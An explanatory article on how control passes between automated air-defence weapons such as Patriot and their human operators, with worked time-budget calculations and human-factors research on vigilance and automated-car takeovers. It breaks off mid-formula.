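# Returning Control of Automated Weapons to Human Operators in Time

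## How control passes between an automated weapon and its operator

An automated weapon can carry out some or all of an attack, from finding a target to firing at it, without a person performing each step. Armed forces have long used such weapons in air and missile defence, where a crew may have only minutes between detecting an incoming missile and its impact. The crew, or operator, supervises the weapon while it works and has authority to stop it. In a hand-back, the weapon returns a decision to the operator, which may have to happen within seconds in a fast engagement.

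The U.S. Army's Patriot, which fires guided missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles, is a well-documented example. It entered service in 1984 with two firing modes. In one, it fires only when the crew tells it to, and in the other, it fires unless the crew stops it.

### Supervisory control and why air defence adopted it

Engineers call the crew's job supervisory control, meaning that a person sets goals and limits, watches a machine act, and steps in when needed. The idea grew out of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's interest in space flight. A controller on the ground cannot continuously steer a distant spacecraft when each signal takes minutes or hours to arrive, so Sheridan proposed dividing the control intelligence between the people on the ground and the computers on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applied his scheme to air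 defence crews. The operator uses one computer, which displays information and accepts commands, and that computer directs a second one, which runs the process. The operator's remaining tasks are to plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when something goes wrong, and learn from the result.

Air defence came to this arrangement gradually. Gun crews needed little coordination because they fired large numbers of shells at whatever threatened them. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so from the mid-1950s commanders had to pick the unit best placed to destroy each attacker with one missile, or at most two, while keeping track of their own fighters in the same sky. Computers at first passed messages and stored data, then began to recommend which unit should engage each target. Patriot's designers built that decision logic into the weapon itself.

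Ballistic missile defense pushed automation further. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and leave too little time for a person to take part in each step. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the interceptor and target both travel so fast that a human step adds lag and makes a hit less likely. Operators who had to handle each engagement themselves could also be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, where many missiles arrive together.

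### A Patriot engagement in two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a truck-mounted control station where the crew sits at consoles. One officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides that relies on a newspaper interview for the crew's roles. A battalion control centre supervises the batteries, and permission to fire often comes from higher up. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) traces that permission from the area air defence commander, or a regional or sector deputy, through a liaison officer to the battalion-level task force or the battery.

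According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter in an Army reference handbook, the radar begins an engagement by searching its sector, detecting an object and tracking it, and the system labels the object friendly, hostile or unknown. Software in the control station then determines which hostile tracks pose a threat and ranks them in the order to engage them. Once an engagement goes ahead, the computer sends a launch command to a launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. After launch, the radar detects the missile and opens a two-way data link, which the computer uses to steer the missile towards the target until the missile's own seeker finds it.

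Hawley sets out what the operator does while this happens.

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and classification | Adds outside information and context to the computer's label | Same |
| Judging the target | Works out whether it is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow a shot | Same |
| Decision to fire | Must authorise the engagement, or the system will not fire | Must halt the engagement, or the system will fire |
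| Missile flight | Can abort the missile | Same |

Semi-automatic mode is therefore an approval mode, and automatic mode is a veto mode. Bertuccelli matches them to two older terms from the study of automation, management by consent and management by exception. On paper, the modes differ only in what happens when the crew doesn't respond. If the crew is distracted, confused or late, a weapon in approval mode holds its fire, which risks letting a real missile through, while a weapon in veto mode shoots, which risks friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

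In practice, the upper rows change too. A crew in approval mode has a reason to examine each target, because the weapon won't fire until the crew approves, but in veto mode the crew can leave that examination to the computer. Bertuccelli lists automatic mode as quicker and involving less human processing of information.

Military writers often describe the same distinction in terms of a control loop. An operator in the loop must act before the weapon fires, one on the loop watches and can interrupt, and one out of the loop has no say before the weapon acts. Sheridan drew a finer scale of ten levels, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it allows a limited time for a veto. From level seven upwards, it acts first and informs the operator afterwards, if at all. Patriot's two modes fit levels five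 and six. If the veto period at level six is too short for anyone to use, the operator has no more control than at level seven.

Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who has lost track of what the automation is doing. A crew that is officially "on the loop" under regulations can still be out of the loop in this sense.

Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that operators have few options between leaving it alone and switching it off. He calls the mode "mostly all-or-none", with few "decision leverage points", or places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. The override and the in-flight abort come at the end of the engagement process, so operators can use them to cancel a shot but not to correct the mistaken label that led to it.

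A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. That suited a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace, where it is considerably more likely to mislabel an object.

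The Army at first told Patriot units not to use automatic mode at all. Crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and practice changed again after Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Under a later Army manual quoted by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the system still detects and tracks targets but a person decides whether and when to fire. Against ballistic missiles, and against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, the operator may choose either mode and typically uses automatic.

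### Two kinds of hand-back

Sheridan distinguished between sharing control, in which a person and a computer handle different parts of a job at the same time, and trading control, in which one takes over from the other. Hawley and colleagues classify a Patriot operator's switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as a trade, and they note that the operator can take control back. How hard that is depends on who starts the trade.

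Sometimes the machine initiates the transfer of control. In every semi-automatic engagement, it stops when it reaches a decision and presents that decision to the operator. The operator then knows that a choice is due and which target it concerns, and no missile launches without a response. The operator may still choose badly. People who rely on automated advice pay less attention to information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias, and a crew affected by it may approve any recommendation on the screen.

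In the other kind of hand-back, the operator takes over a decision without a prompt from the machine. This is harder because the operator must first notice a problem that the display may not show. If the computer has mislabelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, the system will show the engagement as going well. Patriot has automatic checks that prevent the missile's motor from igniting if there is a fault in its start-up sequence, and the system reports the defect to the control station. But these checks only cover the missile's condition, so a working missile aimed at the wrong aircraft passes them all. The operator's reason to doubt the target has to come from elsewhere, perhaps a radio call from another unit or a track that moves in a way no ballistic missile would.

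Hawley and colleagues collect several reasons why operators miss such signs. Even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also need to know how the system should behave, which takes expertise in it and suitable displays. Automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until it is too late to act. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this problem in the 1980s. When something abnormal occurs, operators whom automation has removed from direct control take longer to detect and correct it.

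Much of this evidence comes from factories, cockpits and laboratories rather than missile crews. It still seems reasonable to apply it to Patriot operators, since their work is similar. Bertuccelli compares their job to those of air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, who watch for long periods and then must respond quickly and precisely to an event.

### Authority, means and knowledge

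An operator who spots an error can act on it only if they have permission to stop the weapon, a control that works, and enough understanding to know when to use it.

The officer with the authority to forbid a shot may be at a distant headquarters, while the controls are in the battery's shelter. According to the U.S. Army manual, the liaison officer between them relies mainly on voice or on a data link borrowed from the host headquarters. An order to stop can therefore reach the crew only as fast as that connection allows. In other cases, a crew member may have the control within reach but believe that standing orders do not allow them to use it.

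The Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* states that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision, and Bertuccelli's slides show the engage and override controls directly in front of the operator. The interface, meaning the screens, switches and software that connect a person to a weapon, lets people monitor the weapon and deactivate or override it. But Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says the design must let operators achieve what they are trying to do, and operators must be adequately trained to use it. She adds that commanders can also exercise control through preset limits, which are restrictions on such things as target type, area and time that they fix before an engagement begins. The interface matters most when those limits fail or when events no longer match the plan behind them.

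Knowledge is the hardest of the three to inspect. An auditor can read the orders and test the switch, but neither shows whether the person at the console has situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what will probably happen next. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army's assessment of Patriot after 2003 found the main human shortfall was a loss of effective control. Effective control was defined as operators, rather than the automated system, making the final decision on each engagement. Hawley writes that in the hands of an inadequately trained crew, an automated system is "a de facto fully automated system". He adds that air defence units had worked for about two decades under a legal requirement for "positive human control", similar to the Pentagon's later policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Nobody had clearly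 defined the requirement, and officials would declare it met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

### The difficulty at the centre

Air defence is automated because people are too slow, but human operators remain because automation makes mistakes. Bainbridge saw the same problem in industrial plants, where designers installed an automatic controller because it outperformed a person, then left a person to check that it was working properly. If engineers could specify the right behaviour completely, a computer would carry it out faster and more reliably, and a human monitor would add little. Operators are most useful in ambiguous situations, which also take them the longest to understand.

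Better automation does not remove the problem and can make it worse. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments on a simulated command task in which the more reliable the automation had been, the more harm it did when it failed. Hawley says current systems are in a "dangerous middle ground", too prone to error in unusual situations to run alone and too automated for people to intervene effectively.

Hawley considers a high level of automation necessary against a mass missile attack. He also warns that operators who distrust the machine may supervise it so closely that it cannot do its work. A good supervisor has to leave the weapon alone almost all the time and still catch the rare engagement that is wrong. Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to ask people to do this reliably. His view rests on long experience and on research into other kinds of automation, not on a measured rate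 of failed interventions. It will not apply equally to every weapon, because one crew may have two minutes to question a target and another only ten seconds.

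## How much time an engagement leaves for a human decision

Whether a crew gets two minutes or ten seconds depends mainly on how far away the radar detects the threat and how fast the threat flies. The crew can't spend all of that time deciding, because tracking the target and launching the interceptor (the missile or shell that the defender fires) take some of it, and the interceptor's flight to the target takes more. Available time is what remains for a person to decide.

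### Working out the available time

The calculation starts from the nearest point at which the defender can accept an interception. If an interceptor hits a missile too close to a ship, the wreckage may still strike the ship, and if it misses, there may be no time for another attempt. The steps are:

1. Divide the distance between the detection point and the nearest acceptable intercept point by the threat's speed. This gives the time the threat takes to get there.
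2. Subtract machine time, which the weapon spends on tracking the target and launching the interceptor.
3. Subtract the interceptor's flight time to the intercept point.

Available time = (detection distance − nearest intercept distance) ÷ threat speed − machine time − interceptor flight time

The following example uses invented figures. A ship's radar detects a missile 24 km away, flying straight at the ship. The ship must intercept it at least 6 km away, so the missile has 18 km to cover before it reaches that limit. Machine time is 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes another 10. At 300 metres per second (m/s), the missile covers the 18 km in 60 seconds, which leaves the operator 60 − 20 = 40 seconds to decide. At 900 m/s, it takes 20 seconds, which leaves the operator no time.

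| Threat speed (invented example) | Time to reach the 6 km limit | Available time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 60 s | 40 s |
| 450 m/s | 40 s | 20 s |
| 600 m/s | 30 s | 10 s |
| 900 m/s | 20 s | 0 s |
| 1,200 m/s | 15 s | −5 s |

The operator's time shrinks by a larger proportion than the total time because the machine and the interceptor take 20 seconds regardless of the threat's speed. A negative result means even a fully automatic weapon would fire too late to intercept the threat at the limit.

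The operator must also decide earlier than the screen might lead them to expect. If tracking takes 6 of the 10 seconds of machine time and launching takes 4, the track of the 300 m/s missile appears 6 seconds after detection, and the operator must decide by the 46th second. The missile is then still about 10 km away and 34 seconds from the ship.

A weapon in veto mode might fire as soon as it has a firm track, leaving the operator only the 4 seconds of launch preparation. A designer who wants a usable veto must therefore make the weapon wait a fixed period before firing, up to the full 40 seconds.

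Small changes in the inputs greatly affect the time available for a decision. If the radar detects the 300 m/s missile at 18 km instead of 24 km, the operator has 20 seconds instead of 40. Protecting another ship also reduces the time. Suppose a merchant ship is 5 km closer to the threat, on the same line, and also needs 6 km of clearance. The interceptor must then meet the missile 11 km from the warship, which takes about 18 seconds at the same average speed. Even with detection at 24 km, the operator has only 15 seconds.

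### Stopping a missile after launch

Some interceptors accept commands in flight, so an operator who had no time before launch may still have some afterwards. The sum for this abort window is:

Abort window = interceptor flight time − time before the missile can receive commands − time an abort needs to take effect

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the interceptor can't receive commands for its first 2 seconds of flight, and that an abort order takes 3 seconds to reach it and turn it away or destroy it. With a 10-second flight, the abort window is 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 seconds. The operator has those 5 seconds even against the 900 m/s missile, when there was no time to decide before launch.

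The operator can start thinking before the abort window opens. In the 900 m/s case, the track appears at 6 seconds, the interceptor leaves at 10, and the last useful abort order comes at 17. The operator therefore has 11 seconds to study the track, although an abort order works only during the last 5.

An abort is dangerous if the threat turns out to be real. If the operator aborts at the 17th second and immediately orders a replacement, the second interceptor will meet the missile about 2 km from the ship, well inside the 6 km limit. Gun shells have no abort window because the operator cannot recall them.

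When a missile's flight is short, a human has very little time to abort it. In January 2024, the British destroyer HMS Diamond fired a Sea Viper missile at a drone launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen and was attacking ships in the Red Sea and Gulf of Aden. The Royal Navy's *Diamond downs drone number nine in her third action* (2024) reports that the missile reaches Mach 4, four times the speed of sound, within seconds of launch and that it struck the drone "seconds later". At a steady Mach 4, a missile covers 10 km in under 8 seconds. With the allowances above, its abort window would be less than 3 seconds.

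A crew may be unable to use an abort window even when one exists. After a Patriot missile shot down a U.S. Navy jet in 2003, an Army board concluded that the officer in charge had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls that finding an obvious case of hindsight bias.

### Ballistic missiles

An operator needs as long to approve an engagement as to veto it. Approval mode requires more spare time because a late answer lets the threat through, so a commander should choose it only if the crew will nearly always decide in time. A veto is useful even if the crew can catch only some of the errors. If the time available is shorter than human reaction time, the operator cannot make a real decision in either mode.

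The best-known recent figure for a ground battery comes from Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, which Iran attacked with ballistic missiles in June 2025. General Dan Caine, the top U.S. military officer, said at a briefing that the Patriot crews knew they would have about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail" (American Rhetoric, *General Dan Caine*). That covers the whole engagement, so the time for a human decision was shorter, but Caine did not break the figure down.

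Before the two minutes began, headquarters had ordered the batteries to point north, and soldiers outside the control vehicle had turned a key that gave the lieutenant inside control of the missiles. Doing either after detection would have used some of the 120 seconds.

Ships in the Red Sea had less time. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* reproduces a CBS television report from early 2024, in which Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same range and added that his ship could detect the missiles one to two minutes before they arrived. That leaves 45 to 111 seconds of the warning time that were not available for the captain's decision. Tracking the missile, predicting where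 it will land and flying an interceptor out to it would take up much of that time, but neither officer said how long each step takes.

Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of another destroyer, USS Carney, gave a slightly wider range. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes him as saying that it took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time, his crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and within reach of their weapons, and then make sure that nobody was on deck. It isn't clear whether he meant the time the missile left them or the time they usually took. These are rounded figures that serving officers gave to journalists, and Robertson declined to discuss which weapons he had used.

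HMS Diamond's crew had two minutes to act after a shout of "fireball" announced a launch. They spent much of that time working out whether there was a missile they needed to shoot down. BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks* describes a night when the Houthis fired four anti-ship ballistic missiles, none of which directly threatened the ship. Two days later, another warning woke the crew at 03:20, but that missile flew out of range and fell into the sea. The ship later shot down a ballistic missile, and in Forces News' *Drone-killer HMS Diamond tweaked tactics to down waves of Houthi attacks*, its captain said his crew had been well drilled and well prepared for it.

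Nine to 15 seconds is near the lower limit for approval mode. The American captains describe deciding in that time, but their crews had rehearsed the decision and the target was easy to recognise. Stancy reports in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* that Robertson's crew also relied on pre-planned responses, so they were choosing from actions they had already worked out. A less prepared crew, or one facing several missiles at once, would have time only for a veto.

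### Cruise missiles and drones

Anti-ship cruise missiles are slower than ballistic missiles but fly just above the sea, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are fairly close. Captain Pascal Forissier, whose French frigate Provence deployed to the Red Sea in late 2024, put their speed at around 1,000 km/h (about 280 m/s) in an interview in Duchêne's *Au cœur de l'action en mer Rouge*. That is close to the speed of the slower missile in the worked example. With the example's distances, the operator would have about 45 seconds, enough for approval. If the radar first saw the missile at 15 km, the operator would have 12 seconds.

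At very short range, a crew doesn't have time to consider a shot and still take it. The CBS report in the Rev transcript mentions a U.S. destroyer that used its weapon of last resort, a rapid-firing defensive gun, against a Houthi cruise missile a mile away. At the speed Forissier gives, that missile was about 6 seconds from the ship, so somebody has to decide earlier whether the gun may fire.

Propeller drones leave far more time. Forissier gave their speed as roughly 180 km/h, or 50 m/s. According to ItaMilRadar's *New details on the action of the ITS Caio Duilio* (2024), the crew of the Italian destroyer Caio Duilio spotted a drone about 8 miles away after sunset in March 2024, confirmed at about 6 miles that it was not an allied aircraft, and opened fire with a 76 mm gun at about 4 miles. The ship's commander, Andrea Quondamatteo, says in L'Unione Sarda's *The Commander of the Duilio*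 that he made the decision when the drone reached 4 miles.

None of these accounts gives that drone's speed. If it flew at 50 m/s, it took between two and two and a half minutes to go from 8 miles to 4, depending on whether the miles were land or nautical. It would have needed the same time again to reach the ship. A person could identify the target, think, and approve the shot with time to spare.

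Drones use up much of that extra time because they are hard to identify. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), an American officer says that a missile out of Yemen is obvious from its speed and origin, whereas drones "act like airplanes", which may be friendly. A former destroyer captain said that when a drone is at the same bearing and range as a friendly jet, watchstanders or the radar can swap the two tracks. The crew then has to select the track, identify it and question it again. He called this hard with a couple of aircraft, and very hard with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

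The calculation above covers a single threat. If four tracks arrive together and each leaves 40 seconds for a decision, a crew that examines them one after another has 10 seconds for each. When HMS Diamond was attacked in January 2024, the BBC reported 18 drones, while the ship's captain told Forces News that 30 or 40 were in the air. Each drone was slow enough for approval mode, but the crew had to divide its attention among all of them.

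### Mortar rounds and rockets fired at vehicles

The Red Sea accounts do not cover the following two shorter-range cases, so their times are calculated from assumed launch speeds, ignoring air resistance. A mortar bomb fired at 200 m/s and an angle of 60 degrees lands about 3.5 km away after 35 seconds. If a defensive gun needs 10 seconds of machine time and 2 seconds of shell flight, and must hit the bomb at least 3 seconds before it lands, the operator has 20 seconds to decide. A bomb fired at 100 m/s and 45 degrees from about 1 km away lands after 14 seconds, which leaves the operator no time because the defence needs 15 seconds even without a human decision.

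An active protection system on an armoured vehicle detects an incoming anti-tank rocket and destroys it close to the vehicle. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 200 m/s arrives in half a second. That is too little time for anyone to approve or veto the interception, so the crew can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on.

| Threat | Speed or warning | Time for a person | What it leaves room for |
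|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | About 180 km/h (Duchêne) | Minutes for one drone | Approval |
| Cruise missile, early detection | About 1,000 km/h (Duchêne) | About 45 s with the example's distances | Approval |
| Cruise missile a mile away | About 6 s to impact | None | Neither |
| Ballistic missile against a base | About 120 s in all (American Rhetoric) | Less than 120 s, no breakdown | Veto; approval if tracking and flight leave enough |
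| Ballistic missile against a ship | 1 to 2 min (Rev) | 9 to 15 s (Rev) | Veto; approval for a rehearsed crew |
| Mortar bomb | 14 to 35 s of flight (assumed) | 0 to 20 s | Veto at longer range, neither close in |
| Rocket fired at a vehicle | 0.5 s of flight (assumed) | None | Neither |

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogue 28 air defence systems and argue that speed, task complexity and the demands on operators have made human control effectively meaningless in some situations. Using the last-resort gun is a good candidate, but the Italian commander's decision about a single slow drone is not. The same ship can face both situations in one deployment, so judging the weapon as a whole would obscure the difference in how much time there is to decide.

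Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer approval mode, except when almost no time remains, because it keeps the operator actively involved. Their hardest case is defence against hypersonic weapons, which fly faster than Mach 5. They don't say how many seconds count as almost none. That limit depends on operator time, which is how long a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act.

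### What buys time and what it costs

Detecting a threat farther away adds the most time when the threat is slow. Each extra kilometre adds 20 seconds against a 50 m/s drone, just over 3 seconds against a 300 m/s missile, and about 1 second against a 900 m/s missile. In the worked example, the radar would have to detect the 900 m/s missile at 42 km instead of 24 km to give the operator 20 seconds.

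Navies found several ways to detect threats at longer range. Forissier told Duchêne that French ships relied on a specialised system for early warning of ballistic missiles, and that the navy fitted several ships with a new optical sensor within months because it let crews identify threats from further away. A helicopter let his frigate deal with threats at a greater distance.

Crews can also learn to recognize signs of a coming launch. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez said in the Rev transcript that an attack often came 5 or 10 minutes after the Houthis sent up a surveillance drone. This warning lets the crew be alert and clear the deck in advance, though it doesn't give them more time once a missile is in the air.

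Detecting threats from farther away or with more sensitive sensors can produce more false alarms, and ruling them out can take up the time gained. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that Red Sea radars regularly show streaks that look like something approaching at 780 knots, about 400 m/s, and then vanish. Crews who routinely dismiss these streaks may one day dismiss a real missile.

Removing steps between detection and launch saves the same number of seconds at any threat speed, so cutting machine time from 10 seconds to 5 gives the operator 5 more seconds against every missile in the example. The Royal Navy describes HMS Diamond's crew shutting down ventilation and hearing a warning over the loudspeakers between the officer's decision and the launch. Any such drill reduces the time left for the decision unless the crew can do it earlier. Getting outside permission can take even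 longer. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force required its own approval for each Patriot shot, and Hawley notes that ballistic missile engagements were often too short for that to be practical.

The defender can also launch later and accept an interception closer to the ship. Moving the limit from 6 km to 3 km lengthens the missile's flight before interception and shortens the interceptor's. At the same average interceptor speed, the available time rises from 40 to 55 seconds against the 300 m/s missile, and from 0 to about 8 seconds against the 900 m/s missile. But at 3 km, the faster missile is little more than 3 seconds from the ship, and if the interceptor misses, the missile will probably hit unless a gun stops it.

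Waiting can also leave no time for a second shot. If the ship fires at the 300 m/s missile 10 seconds after detection, the interceptor meets it about 14 km out. If the interceptor misses, the crew has about 13 seconds to see the miss and order another shot before the 6 km deadline. If the operator takes the full 40 seconds to order the first shot, there is no time for a second. Losing that second shot is serious because the Navy used about two rounds per incoming missile in the Red Sea, according to a speech by Vice Admiral Brendan McLane quoted in Defense.info's *Capital Ships and the Houthi Challenge*. A ship can instead fire two interceptors together, but this uses both before the crew knows whether the first would have been enough.

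A faster interceptor gives the operator more time to decide before launch but less time to abort afterwards. If it reaches the 6 km point in 5 seconds instead of 10, the operator gains 5 seconds to decide but loses the 5-second abort window.

Layered defences let a crew wait longer because another weapon can fire if the first fails. According to Nieberg, Robertson said the Carney's crew used its five-inch gun on targets that were predictable enough, partly to save missiles. McLane described crews increasingly using guns, electronic jamming and aircraft against modest threats. But if the crew waits too long to use the outer layer, or the outer layer misses, the last-resort gun has to fire within seconds, leaving the operator no decision to make.

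## How long an operator needs to take control back

Operator time starts when the first sign of a problem reaches the crew and ends when the crew knows that its order has taken effect. In between, the operator must notice the sign, rebuild situation awareness, decide, act, and confirm that the action worked. These steps can overlap, since a person may reach for a control while still deciding, but different things delay each one.

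| Part | What the operator does | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees or hears that something needs attention | A long quiet watch, a gradual change, no alert |
| Rebuilding situation awareness | Works out what is present, what it means and what will happen next | Time out of the loop, a crowded display, poor knowledge of the system |
| Deciding | Chooses whether to let the engagement continue | Conflicting evidence, an unfamiliar case, permission that must come from elsewhere |
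| Acting | Gives the order or works the control | Several steps, a control the operator rarely uses |
| Confirming | Checks that the order took effect | Slow or ambiguous feedback |

Suppose, with invented figures, that an inattentive operator takes 4 seconds to notice a problem, 12 to understand the situation, 5 to decide, 2 to act and 3 to confirm, for a total of 26 seconds. The 300 m/s missile in the earlier worked example left 40 seconds, so this operator would have 14 to spare. The 450 m/s missile left only 20 seconds, so this operator's order, sent after 23, would be too late.

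An operator who was already following the track might notice the problem in 1 second and need only 2 more to understand it. With the same 5 seconds to decide and 2 to act, the order would go out after 10 seconds, half the time the faster missile allows.

The time needed to take control back includes the time it takes, after giving the order, to confirm that it worked. If the crew learns that the order failed only when time has run out, it can't try again.

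### A minute of panic after a day of boredom

In 2004, Hawley received an email with a question from Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then home of the Army's air defence school. Vane wanted to know how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley took the panic to be the crew's scramble to get back into the loop and recover enough situation awareness to decide whether to intervene. On that reading, the crew spends much of that minute on what the second row of the table covers.

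Boredom mainly affects the first row. Hawley and colleagues take the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display from Davies and Parasuraman's 1982 work on vigilance, and a single shift lasts many times longer. Ordering a crew to concentrate harder won't remove the limit. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but people can fill one in without thinking about what the entries mean. The finding concerns displays on which little happens, so it is much weaker evidence about a crew watching a busy sky.

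Operators also take longer to notice a problem that develops gradually. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give the example of a robot with a slightly miscalibrated gyro. The robot drifts steadily off course, with no single moment when it clearly goes wrong. An air defence crew would likewise find it harder to notice that a track had stopped behaving like a missile if the change were gradual rather than sudden.

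Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify, which tend to be the easier ones, and operators keep whatever is left. Because the machine does the routine work, operators lose the repetition that would keep them quick and accurate. They have to step in when something abnormal is already happening, which takes more skill than normal operation did.

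Hawley writes that Patriot crews don't stay in hands-on roles long enough to become truly proficient. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years' experience with the system, and the eight trainers averaged 13. Pilots face a similar problem when a computer takes over one of their tasks during busy periods and returns it afterwards. Ballas (1992) treats the return to manual control as a separate design problem because the pilot does the task only intermittently.

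### Experiments on people out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether people who have lost touch with a task are slower when they have to take it back. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because watching a program produce an answer does not require the understanding of the situation that working it out does.

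Psychologists later pooled 18 experiments, including this one, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if results improved as the machine did more of the work and negative if they got worse.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
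| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance in routine operation but made it worse when the automation failed, though the harm was less consistent than the benefit. Of the nine experiments that tested automation failures, five found this harm, three found no clear effect, and one suggested the opposite. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect, and two found a gain. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had one of the clearest results, with a correlation of −0.84 between the degree of automation and both situation awareness and performance after the failure.

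Performance after a breakdown suffered most when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. The correlation across that boundary was −0.90, but it comes from only two experiments, which is a weak basis for a rule. The result is still relevant to Patriot, which is well past that boundary in automatic mode.

In the experiment in Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), automating the execution of a task caused more trouble than automating the choice among options. Thirty people worked through simulations at different levels of automation, with several failures. They recovered worse when the machine had been carrying out the task for them. When the machine selected among the options, they reported a lower workload and had higher situation awareness.

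In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots flew with a simulated weapon and had no automation, full automation, or a computer that found and identified the target but left the release decision to them. They responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept that decision than under full automation. An operator who has to approve each shot may therefore begin taking back control sooner than one who only has to veto.

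These experiments show whether automation improves or worsens people's performance, but a rank correlation can't be used to calculate how many seconds an operator needs to take control back. Most participants in the 18 pooled experiments were students, and participants were not trained with practice failures beforehand. A trained crew might do better, or it might trust a familiar machine more and do worse.

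### Timed hand-backs in cars

Research on cars has produced the most data on how long people need to take back control. A conditionally automated car drives itself within certain limits and lets the driver do something else, such as watch a video. Before it reaches a limit, it signals the driver to take over. The time between that signal and the limit is called the time budget, and it corresponds to the available time in an engagement.

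Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles published from 2010 onwards on returning control from automated vehicles to drivers. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

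The review draws on a 2019 meta-analysis in which Zhang and colleagues collected 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Because these are means, individual drivers must have varied even more. Times from real cars were shorter. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from the same data.

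Drivers needed longer to take back control in heavier traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Traffic made more difference than what the driver had been doing, which suggests that much of the delay came from working out the scene. Age had no clear effect in that experiment, but in a study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61.

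Anyone setting a time limit for operators to take back control of a weapon needs to know how long slow operators take, because a limit based on the average would leave too little time for a sizeable minority. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most people cluster at the fast end while a few take much longer. When Melcher and colleagues gave drivers 10 seconds to take over, the median time was 3.5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds.

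### First response and regained competence

Drivers can put a hand on the wheel faster than they can understand what is happening on the road. Some researchers measure takeover time only up to "motor readiness", when the driver presses a button or grips the wheel again. Liang and colleagues reject this measure because it barely changes from one situation to another. It mostly records a reflex, so it can't show how long a driver took to understand a difficult scene.

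Operators make their first conscious input well before they regain full control. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers 7 seconds to take over. The average driver steered or braked after 2.89 seconds, but the drivers still had low situation awareness. Eriksson and Stanton later reported that 7 seconds, a common limit in experiments, may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

Liang and colleagues therefore split the budget in two:

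Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

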